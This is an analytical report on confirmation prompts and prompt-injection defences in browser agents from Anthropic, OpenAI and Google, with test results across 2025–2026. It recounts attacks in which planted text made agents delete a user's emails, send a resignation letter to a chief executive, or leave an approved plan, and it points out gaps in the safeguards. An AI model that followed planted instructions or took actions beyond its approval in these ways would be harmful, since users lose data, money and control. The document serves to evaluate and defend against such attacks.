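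Anthropic advised people to use this mode only on trusted sites and while actively supervising. Other features made it easier to leave Claude unsupervised. From mid-September it could keep working after the user switched tabs, and from late September it could notify the user when it needed permission. A user who returned to answer a notification may have missed everything that led to the request. Operator's watch mode, by contrast, had paused on sensitive sites if the user became inactive.

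### Approving a plan in advance

On 24 November, Anthropic added a mode called "Ask before acting" that lets users approve a whole task at once, according to its *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025). Claude first turns the user's request into a plan. Zenity Labs extracted the list of tools Claude can use and found one that produces short descriptions of the intended actions and a list of the website domains Claude expects to visit. The side panel shows the plan, and the user approves it or asks for changes.

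After that, Claude can read, click and type on the listed sites without asking again. It is supposed to come back to the user if it needs another site or a step outside the plan, and before a few actions that are hard to undo. Anthropic's *Getting Started with Claude in Chrome* and the help pages that accompanied it in December 2025 set out the rules for both modes. (Anthropic has since moved to three modes, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*.)

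| Action | "Ask before acting", once the user has approved a plan | "Act without asking" |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and clicking on a site in the plan | No question | No question |
| Opening a site outside the plan | Asks | No plan to compare with |
| Downloading a file | Asks | Not on the list of exceptions |
| Making a purchase | Asks | Should ask |
| Creating an account | Asks | Should ask |
| Permanently deleting files | Barred | Should ask on one list, barred on another |
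| Trading shares, getting past a bot check | Barred | Barred |

The help pages contradicted one another. They listed permanent deletion both as an action that needed explicit permission and as one that Claude must never take. Typing sensitive information into a website needed permission according to one page and was prohibited according to another. Users could not tell from these pages whether Claude would ask or refuse. If Anthropic's instructions to the model were similarly mixed, Claude may have been inconsistent too.

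A plan for buying the kettle might name one shop and describe searching, comparing and filling the cart. Suppose a planted review contains an instruction to open the user's mailbox. The mail site isn't in the plan, so Claude should stop and ask, and the user can easily refuse because buying a kettle doesn't require email. But if the review only leads Claude to choose the seller's own kettle, every step fits the plan, so checking against the plan wouldn't make Claude stop.

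An attack within an approved site is harder to stop. In an example Anthropic gave in November, a user asks Claude to read recent emails and draft replies to meeting requests. One email contains hidden instructions to forward confidential messages to an outside address. The plan has to include the mail site, so the list of domains doesn't block the attack. To stop it, Claude would have to notice that forwarding was not part of the plan, or that the messages were sensitive. The December list of actions requiring explicit permission didn't mention sending messages. Operator's list had, and Comet reportedly asked before sending emails by then.

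Claude for Chrome could read hostile text before it showed the user a plan. Claude took a screenshot of the active tab when the user opened the side panel, so text on that page could influence the plan. Zenity Labs also found that Claude made a new plan for every interaction, not only at the start of a session. By the second request, Claude would normally have read the pages the first one required. The user still saw each plan before it took effect, but had to notice any extra site or odd step that hostile text had introduced.

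Anthropic said that Claude would not deviate from an approved plan without asking. Zenity Labs asked Claude to summarise a page and approved a simple plan, but Claude then went to Wikipedia, which was not in the plan. No attacker was involved, no harm resulted, and a single case is little evidence of how often Claude departed from approved plans. But code could have compared the new address with the approved list and stopped Claude. Zenity Labs doesn't mention whether the tester had already given Claude access to Wikipedia. If not, either no such check existed or it had a gap.

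Some of Claude's tools made its actions harder to check. Claude could run JavaScript code in the page the user had open, so one command could replace several clicks, as in OpenAI's script-based design for developers. Claude could also list a page's network requests, which according to Zenity Labs could expose login tokens. None of Anthropic's lists of actions to confirm included reading such data.

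A plan replaces many small questions with one larger one, which should reduce approval fatigue. But Zenity Labs expected the constant planning to tire users out and tempt them to switch to "Act without asking", which they could do from a menu next to the chat box.

### The August tests

Before the launch, Anthropic tested the agent on 123 cases of prompt injection, drawn from 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new mitigations and 11.2% of the time with them. The mitigations included better instructions to the model on handling sensitive data and requests for sensitive actions. Anthropic had also begun building and testing classifiers that look for suspicious instructions and unusual requests for data.

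The launch post describes the 23.6% as the rate "without our safety mitigations", but a chart caption describes the same condition as having "only previous safety mitigations", so the agent probably already had some protections. Anthropic also compared the browser agent with its older computer-use tool, which worked from screenshots without the browser interface. The browser agent did better only after the new mitigations were added.

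A rate of 23.6% corresponds to 29 successes in 123 cases. The later rate falls between 13 and 14 successes rather than on a whole number, so Anthropic may have run some cases more than once. If about 14 of 123 attacks succeeded, the true rate for attacks like these could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 7% to 18%. That range is probably too narrow, because each scenario had only about four cases, which are likely to succeed or fail together.

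A second test covered four types of attack specific to browsers. In one, the attacker hides form fields in a page's code, where a person cannot see them. Others use the text of a web address or the title of a tab. The mitigations reduced the success rate of these attacks from 35.7% to 0%.

Anthropic doesn't give the size of the set. The smallest set that could produce a 35.7% success rate has 14 cases, with five successes. In a set that small, all the attacks would fail about one time in 20 even if the true success rate were 19%. The absence of successes is good evidence that the mitigations helped against these attacks, but weak evidence that such attacks had stopped working.

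### The deleted emails

Anthropic described one attack that had worked before the new mitigations. Claude was processing an inbox that contained a malicious email. The attacker, posing as the user's employer, asked for messages to be deleted for security reasons and claimed that no further confirmation was necessary. Claude deleted the user's emails without asking the user.

A confirmation would have given the user a chance to keep the emails, but how good a chance would have depended on its wording. If Claude had repeated its description of the deletion as something the security team had requested, an employee might well have approved, because companies do send such requests. A question that gave the sender's real address and the number of emails would have been more useful. Operator's question about the survey email had a similar weakness.

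With the new mitigations, Claude identified the email as probable phishing and did not act on it. This is better than asking for confirmation, since the user doesn't have to judge anything. However, it's unclear from this result what Claude would have done with a fake email it failed to recognise. The mitigations worked before the confirmation step, and Anthropic didn't say in the launch post whether it had fixed the missing confirmation separately. The post's examples of actions to confirm didn't include deletion.

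### Results without a person answering

Anthropic had called permissions the first line of defence, but it ran all its attack tests in autonomous mode, with most of that defence switched off. This is a sensible way to test a model because nobody has to supervise hundreds of runs and the results do not depend on how alert that person is. However, the launch post does not include an attack rate for the default mode or confirmation recall, which measures how often Claude asked when it should have.

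The default was probably safer, since a person can stop some attacks that would otherwise succeed. If confirmations stop a share s of them, the attack success rate in the default mode is

11.2% × (1 − s).

Neither the August nor the November results give a value for s. If s were 90%, the rate would be about 1.1%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, in which people reviewing commands caught only 13.6% of the dangerous ones. With that value for s, the rate would be about 9.7%, only slightly lower than with no human reviewer.

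The coding study is an imperfect guide. Its testers worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, so they had less to lose than someone whose emails are about to be deleted. Shell commands are also harder to read than a question about deleting emails. Anthropic cites the study in support of automatic approval, which it was promoting. Liao and colleagues' experiment with Operator suggests an s of about 75% for a perfectly attentive user, compared with one who approves everything. Real users probably fall somewhere between these results, so a wide range of values for s remains possible.

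Even in autonomous mode, Claude kept some confirmations for highly sensitive actions. These may have helped lower the attack success rate to 11.2%, but Anthropic, like OpenAI, doesn't say how it scored an attack that ended with the agent asking the user.

### Willison's objection

In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate". He had trouble imagining how releasing this kind of agent could be a good idea without completely reliable protection. He had taken the same view two days earlier in his post on Brave's findings.

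The rate is the share of deliberate test attacks that succeeded, so the risk in ordinary browsing depends on how often users encounter such attacks. If each of the 1,000 pilot users had encountered one attack of this strength in autonomous mode, about 112 would have lost data, emails or money.

Willison knew that the figures came from autonomous mode and that the default mode gave users more control. He still objected to the design because he thought it unreasonable to expect ordinary users to make good decisions about such risks. This is the stronger part of his criticism, because it applies to the mode Anthropic had not measured and would still hold if the model resisted attacks better. The inbox case supports him, since the user would have had to recognize a malicious email that Claude had missed.

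Most of the launch post and the accompanying help article dealt with security, and Willison called Anthropic's approach the most open-eyed he had seen. He recognised that many people wanted this kind of automation and said he disliked having to discourage it.

### Why Anthropic began with 1,000 users

Anthropic agreed that the extension was not ready for everyone. It said that it still had to fix some vulnerabilities and wanted to bring the attack rates much closer to zero before a wider release. It saw browser agents as inevitable and thought the work was urgent because other companies were already releasing them.

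Anthropic's main argument for a pilot was that internal tests cannot reproduce the requests people make, the sites they visit, or how malicious content appears in practice. It planned to use real examples of unsafe behaviour to train its models and classifiers, and to design finer permission controls based on how people worked with the agent. It asked for testers who had no safety-critical or otherwise sensitive setups, and told them to start with trusted sites and avoid financial, legal and medical ones.

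These precautions protected the testers but also made the pilot less informative about attacks. Suppose each of the 1,000 users had Claude read 20 pages a day, and one page in 100,000 contained a planted instruction. Over the first three weeks, Claude would have read 420,000 pages and encountered about four attacks. At an 11.2% success rate, probably none would have succeeded. Testers who kept to trusted sites would have encountered even fewer attacks. A pilot of this size can reveal a lot about ordinary mistakes and which questions annoy people, both of which matter for confirmations. But Anthropic still had to get most of its evidence about attacks from people it asked to attack the agent.

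Anthropic expanded the pilot to 10,000 users on 16 September and admitted the rest of the Max subscribers on its waiting list on 29 September.

### The November results

On 24 November 2025 Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers and published new test results. This time it used an automated attacker that adapts to the model, trying and combining techniques known to be effective. The attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, counting only those the model encountered.

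| Model | Model alone | With the old safeguards | With the improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The old safeguards prevented only 5% to 22% of the attacks that would have succeeded against the model alone, depending on the model. The improved safeguards prevented 80% to 86%. They also mattered more than the choice of model, because the oldest model in the table did much better with the improved safeguards than the newest did with the old ones.

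Anthropic attributed its progress to training, classifiers and testing by human experts. In training, it showed Claude simulated web pages with planted instructions and rewarded it for refusing to follow them. The classifiers scan all untrusted content for hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons. Anthropic had improved the classifiers and the way the system adjusts Claude's behaviour after they detect something. It didn't mention confirmations in its account of this work or say in the results whether anyone answered questions during the tests. As in August, the results measure the software's resistance to attacks without showing how much a user's approval added.

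Anthropic's help pages rounded the rate for its current configuration to about 1%, close to the result for Opus 4.5, the newest and most resistant model. The extension had used Haiku 4.5 by default since 15 October, and users who stayed with Haiku would have faced a rate of 2.4%. In December, Anthropic made the extension available on all paid plans. By March 2026, Anthropic's *Getting started with Claude in Chrome* stated that subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan could use only Haiku.

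Administrators of Team and Enterprise accounts could restrict Claude to a list of approved sites, block particular sites or switch the extension off, and employees couldn't override these limits. Anthropic recommended starting with a short list of approved sites. Such a list protects against some of the same attacks as having the user approve Claude's plan, and it also prevents an employee in a hurry from approving an extra site.

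The table shows the percentage of individual attempts that succeeded. At 1.4%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts in each environment succeeds an average of 1.4 times per environment. Anthropic doesn't report whether the successes were spread across environments or concentrated in a few weak ones, with every attempt failing in the rest. This makes a large difference to someone whose attacker can keep sending emails, because if the successes were spread out, the attacker would eventually get through in most environments.

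In a separate benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, very strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% of the time within ten attempts and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the last figure would be about 99%, so some targets evidently withstood repeated attacks. The benchmark did not test the Chrome extension. It compared models from several companies, and Opus 4.5 did better than its competitors.

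Anthropic wrote that a 1% attack success rate "still represents meaningful risk" and that no browser agent is immune to prompt injection. It expected the danger to grow as models took more actions in the real world. It also said that human security researchers consistently outperform automated systems at finding creative attacks, which is a reason to expect skilled people to succeed more often than the automated attacker in its test. Anthropic later confirmed this for Opus 4.5 in *Claude in Chrome is generally available* (2026), reporting that 16.7% of attacks succeeded against the strongest safeguards of November 2025 in a newer test built on the work of professional attackers.

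## ChatGPT Atlas and Gemini in Chrome, from October 2025

OpenAI moved its agent into the user's own browser on 21 October 2025 with ChatGPT Atlas, a complete web browser like Comet. Atlas ran on Macs, and Plus, Pro and Business subscribers could preview a version of ChatGPT agent in it. On 8 December, Google explained how it would secure a similar agent in Chrome. That agent, now called auto browse, runs on Google's Gemini models.

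Both agents can use accounts that the user is already logged in to, so both companies had to decide how much of the protection to leave to the user. OpenAI left much of it to Atlas users, who could stop the agent from using their logins and were supposed to keep watching it on sensitive sites. Google had the browser and a second model make many safety decisions without involving the user.

### Atlas at launch

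According to *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), OpenAI barred the agent from running code in the browser, downloading files, installing extensions, or accessing other programs and files on the computer. OpenAI referred readers to the ChatGPT agent system card for information on attacks through web pages, but the figures there were for an agent that worked outside the user's own browser.

Atlas also relaxed one of the July precautions, the ban on using ChatGPT's memory. If the user had turned on "browser memories", the agent could draw on details that ChatGPT had kept from sites the user visited. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* presents this as a way for the agent to learn more about those sites.

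Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, gave more detail the day after the launch in a long social media post. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, quoted much of it and added his own comments. Stuckey described two controls:

- **Logged-out mode.** The agent works without the cookies that keep the user signed in, so websites treat it as a stranger. If a planted instruction sends it to the user's mailbox, it finds a login page. Stuckey recommended this mode for any task that doesn't need the user's accounts.
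- **Watch mode.** On sensitive sites, Atlas warns the user and pauses the agent if the user leaves the tab.

Stuckey thought logged-in mode was most appropriate for narrow tasks on very trusted sites. For example, he considered it generally safer to ask the agent to add ingredients to a shopping cart than to ask it to review the user's emails and do whatever was needed.

Neither the passages Willison quoted nor the list of safeguards in OpenAI's launch post mentions confirmations. Atlas was still meant to ask for them. Two months later, OpenAI wrote that its agents "are designed to ask for your confirmation" before consequential actions such as completing a purchase or sending an email.

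On launch day, Willison had complained that the main defence seemed to be expecting the user to watch the agent carefully at all times. Stuckey's post only partly changed his mind. He called logged-out mode very smart, and it removes most of what an attacker could steal. But he thought logged-in mode unfairly burdened users by making them judge which sites and tasks were safe.

Willison also tried watch mode on GitHub and on an online banking site. Neither seemed to trigger it, and the agent kept navigating after he switched to another application. The agent may have continued because its tab was still the active one inside Atlas. If so, the rule was weaker than Operator's, which paused the agent when the user became inactive. That would not explain why he saw no sign of watch mode on the banking site, since OpenAI had named financial institutions as an example of where it applied. Two sites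 are too few to show how often watch mode failed, but they do show that users could not count on a pause just because a site was obviously sensitive.

Public demonstrations of attacks began within days. In one reported by Fortune (2025), a web page replaced the user's clipboard contents with a malicious link while the agent was using the page. Requiring confirmation before purchases and emails would not have helped, because the agent only clicks a button. The harm comes later, when the user pastes the link and enters a password on a fake site.

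### The resignation email

In December 2025, OpenAI updated Atlas after finding a new class of attacks in its own tests. It had used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its successes and failures, to train a language model to attack the browser agent. The attacker drafted a planted instruction and sent it to a simulator, which returned what the agent would think and do on reading it. The attacker could then revise and retest the draft several times before producing a final version.

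OpenAI's attacker could see the agent's full reasoning, which users can't, so it had better feedback than an outsider would. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reports that the attacker found strategies that hadn't appeared in human testing or outside reports. Some of the attacks led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps.

In the published demonstration, the attacker placed a malicious email in a user's inbox. The user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent came across the email, followed its instructions and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead of writing the out-of-office reply.

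OpenAI gives sending an email as an example of an action that needs confirmation, but doesn't say whether the agent asked in this case. Either it asked and the person or program acting as the user approved, or the planted text suppressed the confirmation as well as changing the agent's goal. ChatGPT agent's near-perfect recall on high-stakes messages doesn't rule out the second possibility, because it was apparently measured without planted instructions. A user who didn't mean to resign could easily have refused a confirmation that named the recipient and the subject.

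OpenAI trained a new version of the agent's model on the attacks that had worked, gave it to all Atlas users and strengthened the safeguards around it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, OpenAI says the updated agent notices this injection and asks the user how to proceed. This is more useful than a routine request to approve an email, because the user learns that something is wrong. But the agent had been trained against attacks of this type, so its success here is weak evidence that it would notice a new type. OpenAI published no attack success rate before or after the update.

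OpenAI advised users to work logged out where possible, review confirmations carefully and give specific instructions. Following most of this advice might not have protected the user in the demonstration. The task needed access to the mailbox, so the user had to be logged in, and the request to "draft an out-of-office reply" was already specific. The only remaining precaution was to review the confirmation, if one appeared.

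OpenAI also wrote that prompt injection, like online scams, was unlikely ever to be fully solved. The Decoder objected that scams exploit human weaknesses, which people can learn to guard against, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw that OpenAI is responsible for fixing. The objection is fair about responsibility, but the comparison is still useful in practice because organisations that expect some staff to be fooled can limit what a fooled employee can do.

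### A check on data about to leave

OpenAI developed this idea in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026), its guidance for people who build agents. The guidance compares an agent to a customer service worker who can grant refunds. Because some customers will lie to the worker and some lies will succeed, the company's software caps the refunds.

The guidance casts doubt on filters that try to recognise malicious text, because the most effective attacks now read like ordinary business correspondence. Telling them apart from real messages is as hard as detecting a lie, and often has to be done without the necessary context. In one example, which outside researchers reported in 2025, a fake email about staff restructuring worked in 50% of tests when the user had asked for research on their emails about a new employee process.

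OpenAI instead looks at two things an attacker needs, a *source* and a *sink*. A source is a way to influence the agent, such as a planted review. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as opening a link or sending information to a third party. A developer who cannot keep hostile text away from the agent can still put a check at the sink.

OpenAI's check is called Safe Url. It looks for cases in which information that the assistant learned in the conversation is about to go to a third party. When it finds one, ChatGPT does one of two things:

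- It shows the user the information and asks for confirmation.
- It blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way to do the task.

So the check sometimes prompts the user and sometimes resolves the case automatically, but the guidance doesn't specify when it does each. OpenAI says most attacks of this kind fail earlier because the model refuses to take part, and that the check is needed only in rare cases. It gives no figures for either claim.

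Safe Url addresses a gap dating from Operator, whose confirmation rule missed leaks made up of intermediate steps. It checks where the data is going, whether or not the step looks final. In OpenAI's earlier example of a stolen password reset code, this kind of check should catch the code as it leaves in a web address. The user also sees the data itself, so they don't have to trust the agent's description of it, much as in the confirmation card that Irshad and colleagues proposed.

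The mechanism may not cover every route. In Atlas, OpenAI applied it to navigations and bookmarks, and the guidance doesn't mention text that the agent types into a page, which Rehberger used in his demonstrations against Operator. For that route, users may still have depended on the model to detect when it was disclosing information.

Chrome enforces, without asking the user, a fixed limit on the addresses that the model may compose, so the user cannot approve a leak by mistake or allow a harmless exception.

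### What OpenAI's agent asks about now

OpenAI no longer offers Atlas. In *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, OpenAI gave users about 30 days' notice that the browser would stop working on 9 August 2026. The company has split the agent's work among three products, which differ in whose logins they use.

| Product | Where it runs | Logins |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in browser | In the ChatGPT desktop app | Its own; the user signs in there |
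| Chrome extension | In the user's own Chrome | The ones the user already has |
| Cloud browser | On OpenAI's servers | Its own; they last until they expire or the user clears them |

The extension is the closest to Atlas because it works in the user's existing sessions. OpenAI says the agent still applies its own confirmations and lists of allowed and blocked sites there, in addition to the permissions Chrome grants the extension.

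The built-in browser asks before using a new website, unless the user has already allowed that site or chosen a more permissive setting. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* adds that ChatGPT can download files and "may ask" before saving one. Downloads had been impossible in Atlas.

The cloud browser has changed the most. In July 2026, OpenAI limited it to public websites that required no sign-in or payment. It can now sign in to accounts and make payments on supported sites, and it keeps working after the user closes the computer, which is nearly the opposite of watch mode. When nobody is at the screen, a confirmation may be the user's only chance to learn what the agent is about to do.

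OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes three settings for website access. "Always ask" requires the user's approval for each new site. "Auto approve" has ChatGPT review the address and ask only if it seems unsafe. "Always allow" opens every site, and OpenAI advises against it. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* confirms that "Always ask" is the default. Under that default, a user comparing prices at ten unfamiliar shops would have to approve ten sites, and might well change the setting.

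Even after the user allows a site, ChatGPT is supposed to ask in the chat before an action that would be hard to reverse or would commit the user financially or legally, such as a booking or a payment. For passwords, the agent pauses and the user fills in a separate form that the model cannot read. A second model first checks the sign-in request for signs of phishing, and the user can inspect the address and the live page. This improves on an ordinary takeover, in which users have to notice for themselves if a hijacked agent has led them to a fake login page.

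OpenAI is most specific in its help page for site tools, which are functions that a website offers directly to the agent in the desktop app. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* says that these follow the same confirmation requirements as other browser tasks. ChatGPT should ask before:

- sharing personal information
- making a purchase
- deleting data
- changing account permissions
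- sending a message for the user

The first item was missing from Operator's list. Immediately before sending sensitive information, ChatGPT should now explain what it will send, to whom and why, and then ask for approval, even if the user has already approved the site or the whole task. An approval given at the start therefore doesn't cover a leak that a planted instruction causes halfway through. Comet's ongoing permission and Claude's approved plans were both vulnerable to such leaks.

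OpenAI also says that nothing on a website can authorise ChatGPT to take a sensitive action. This is the right rule, but a model has to apply it, and models have confused outside content with the user's instructions before. Operator told the user that the survey email in its test inbox was the user's own. Before each call to a site tool, ChatGPT reviews the call and the information the tool would receive, which gives it another chance to notice a mismatch with the user's request.

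### Results for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's newest published results cover the model GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, not any of the three browser products. They include a comparison of the same models with and without a confirmation requirement.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI tested its models on tasks in realistic workplace applications, including email, web browsing and sales software. The tasks were deliberately hard, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tasks once without its confirmation policy and once with the policy in the model's instructions, which is the default for users. The table shows how often the model caused harm that the user had not authorised.

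| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, without the policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with it | GPT-6 Astra, without the policy | GPT-6 Astra, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised outside message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, the policy prevented about four in five unauthorised transactions but little more than a third of the data leaks. This is consistent with earlier products, whose agents recognised payments more easily than leaks.

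Astra gained much less from the policy, mainly because it made fewer mistakes to begin with. Its overall mistake rate fell from 3.4% to 3.0%, and its rate of data leaks didn't fall. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks alongside these results, so the small differences may be due to chance. With the policy in place, Astra leaked data about as often as GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper model from the previous generation, which leaked data in 4.6% of cases.

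OpenAI doesn't explain how it scored runs in which the model stopped to ask, or what answer the model received. It also doesn't mention planted instructions in these tasks, so the table is evidence about mistakes but doesn't show whether a hijacked model would still follow the policy.

In a separate automated test of resistance to indirect prompt injection, run by OpenAI itself, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra therefore failed about one eighteenth as often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) points out that the older model's percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a breach in real use.

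An outside benchmark shows a smaller gain. The security company Gray Swan used 1,810 selected attacks on agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5% for Astra, about a third of the 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. One likely reason is that OpenAI trained Astra against the same kind of automated attacker that it used in its own test. Gray Swan's figure is probably the better guide to how often a persistent outside attacker would succeed.

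### One purchase in Chrome

Google's agent does more of its checking before telling the user anything. For example, a user might ask auto browse to buy a kettle for under $40.

Chrome first works out which websites belong to the task. Google calls this system Agent Origin Sets (an origin is roughly one website). Under the full design, one set contains sites that the agent may only read, such as a magazine's kettle reviews. The other contains sites where it may also click and type, such as a shop. The agent can send what it has read only to sites in the second set, so a hijacked agent could not post the user's address on an unrelated forum.

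The component that decides which sites are relevant has no access to web content, and the model that plans the task cannot add a site without that component's approval. Chrome can enforce some of this by withholding content from the model. If the shop's page contains an advert from an unrelated site, for example, Chrome does not pass the advert to the agent. In December 2025, Parker acknowledged that Google had started with a simpler version that tracked only the sites where the agent may act, and had yet to add the separate set of read-only sites.

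When Gemini in Chrome's agent proposes to open an online kettle shop, a model checks that the site is relevant to the task, and fixed code checks whether it is on Google's list of sensitive sites. Banks and medical portals require the user's confirmation, but a kettle shop presumably doesn't. As the agent reads the shop's pages, a classifier scans each one for planted instructions and can block actions based on them.

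A planted review on the product page is harder to block than the advert because the shop itself hosts the review, so the limits on sites don't keep it out. If the classifier also misses it, the agent may choose the seller's overpriced kettle and propose adding it to the cart.

The User Alignment Critic, the second model, now checks that step without seeing the page. Since the item is a kettle for under $40, as the user asked, the critic will probably approve the step. If the review had instead sent the agent to the user's mailbox, the critic should have rejected the step and told the planning model to try something else. Brave had recommended this kind of independent check after its attack on Comet.

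At the login page, Chrome asks for permission before Google Password Manager signs the user in. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* shows users where to find the list of sites they have allowed Gemini to sign in to automatically. Permission apparently covers later visits too, until the user removes the site from the list. A user already logged in to the shop wouldn't get this request, because there is no password sign-in to approve.

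The agent then has to fill in the delivery address and pay. According to Google's help page, Gemini "aims to" have the user confirm actions such as submitting a web form, sending messages, changing data and scheduling events. It "may ask" the user to take over to create an account, accept terms of service or finalise a payment.

| Question | What decides it | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Is the site on the sensitive list? | Fixed code | A confirmation, if it is |
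| May Chrome use the saved password? | The user's permission for that site | A request, unless the user has already allowed it |
| Is an address that the model composed known and public? | Fixed code | No question |
| Does the site belong to the task? | A model's judgement, which the browser partly enforces | No question |
| Does the action serve the user's goal? | The separate critic model | Nothing at first; control may return to the user after repeated vetoes |
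| Does the page contain planted instructions? | A classifier | Chrome blocks the action |
| Is the agent about to pay? | Apparently a classifier | A confirmation or takeover, if the classifier recognises the step |

Parker describes the confirmations as a mixture of fixed and model-based checks but doesn't say which kind the payment check is. It is probably model-based, because its description refers to improving its accuracy on edge cases, "like our other safety classifiers", and a fixed rule about a list of addresses has no accuracy to improve in that sense. If so, the fixed checks may never trigger a confirmation for an ordinary purchase in a shop where the user is already logged in, and the payment confirmation would depend on a model recognising the moment of payment.

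### What Google promises

Google's Parker wrote that the agent "will try to pause" before a purchase or payment. In April 2026, Google's help page warned that Gemini might buy or order something without the user's permission. It added that users are responsible for what Gemini does, "including mistakes and unexpected results like purchases."

Google sounded more certain when it addressed business customers in August. In *Future Mode Part 2*, Berschadski (2026) wrote that Chrome enforces the rule by "requiring explicit human approval before any high-stakes action is committed". Google may have made the payment check stricter by then, but Berschadski describes no new mechanism. The post covers the same critic, site limits and log of the agent's steps that Parker had described, so the earlier warning is safer to rely on.

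Businesses get additional controls that don't depend on the agent asking for confirmation. With Chrome's paid enterprise version, a company can apply its data loss prevention rules to the agent as well as to its staff, and employees can't click through them. For example, if an employee isn't allowed to export certain records, the employee's agent isn't either.

For everyone else, Google calls monitoring the most important protection and says its safeguards aren't meant to replace it. Willison's complaint about Atlas applies here too, despite the background checks. Google's usage limits make the advice hard to follow. Subscribers to its AI Ultra plan can start up to 200 tasks a day and run several at once. If each took five minutes, watching all 200 one after another would take almost 17 hours.

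Google tests Chrome with automated systems that build malicious websites to attack it. These systems start from attacks that security researchers wrote and use language models to produce more. Google prioritizes attacks that could reach many people, such as those in adverts and social media posts, and attacks that end in a payment or a stolen password. Parker says engineers see the attack success rate after each change, but he doesn't publish the rate or say how often Chrome pauses before a payment when it should. Google also offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for breaches of the agent's security boundaries. A purchase made without a pause might not qualify, since Google lists it among the agent's possible mistakes.

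### Two answers to the same attack

Chrome's critic would have had a good chance of stopping the resignation letter. Even if the planted email had fully controlled the planning model, the critic would still have compared an email to the chief executive with a request for an out-of-office reply, and it could have detected the mismatch without any information about the malicious email. OpenAI says it fixed the problem in Atlas with a better-trained agent and unspecified improvements to the safeguards around it.

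However, the critic is less useful when the request is broad. If the user had asked the agent to go through the inbox and do whatever was needed, almost any email could count as part of the task. The decision would then be left to the user at the confirmation step, after they had already told the agent to handle things. OpenAI's advice to give specific instructions therefore probably matters just as much in Chrome.

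The two companies also differ on who decides whether a new website belongs to the task. OpenAI's cloud browser asks the user by default, while Chrome leaves the decision to a model. The user knows best what they meant, but someone who has just approved nine sites will probably approve the tenth without looking. A model doesn't have this problem, but if it lets a bad site through, the user may never find out. OpenAI's "Auto approve" setting is close to Google's approach, but Google describes its reviewing model as shielded from untrusted web content, while OpenAI says only that ChatGPT reviews the address.

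## Automatic approval in Claude's browser and desktop agents, 2026

Anthropic's automatic approval covers individual actions, such as opening a page or typing into a form, whereas "Auto approve" in OpenAI's cloud browser applies only to the choice of website. Anthropic first offered automatic approval to programmers, in a preview announced on 24 March in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most paid plans.

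Claude in Chrome now uses the same mechanism. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer tasks that involve a user's files, browser and apps, also has the mode. On 22 October, Anthropic said that automatic approval would become the default in most of its apps the following week for Pro, Max and Team subscribers.

### The three modes

Claude in Chrome has three modes, two of which existed in 2025 under other names.

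| Mode | Name in 2025 | Who checks an ordinary action |
|---|---|---|
| Manually approve | Ask before acting | The user |
| Automatically approve | None | A screening model, which can block the action |
| Skip all approvals | Act without asking | Nobody |

With manual approval in the classic side panel, the user still approves a plan and a list of websites before Claude starts. The newer panel runs as a Cowork session and has no plan. Claude asks before each action, and the user can allow it once, allow everything on that website, or refuse. A user who tires of the questions and allows the whole site gives an ordinary site permission without seeing the intended steps that a plan would have described.

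The newer panel starts in automatic approval and keeps the user's choice if they switch modes, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*. In the 2025 pilot, users had to opt in to being asked fewer questions.

On Enterprise plans, new Cowork tasks start in manual approval by default, except in the Chrome side panel, where they start in automatic approval. Manual approval would be most tedious in the browser because browsing involves many small clicks, but web pages are also a main source of planted instructions. Administrators can change the default or remove the automatic mode.

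Anthropic says that in "Skip all approvals" mode, Claude doesn't pause to ask and nothing checks its actions. The same guide lists three actions that need the user's explicit permission in every mode: changing permission settings, granting authorisations, and entering potentially sensitive information into websites. If both statements are true, these three confirmations depend on Claude deciding to ask, as they did in the autonomous mode of 2025.

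### One action through the screening

In Anthropic's example from 2025, Claude is drafting replies to emails when it reads a hidden instruction to forward other messages to a stranger. The screening would now work in these steps:

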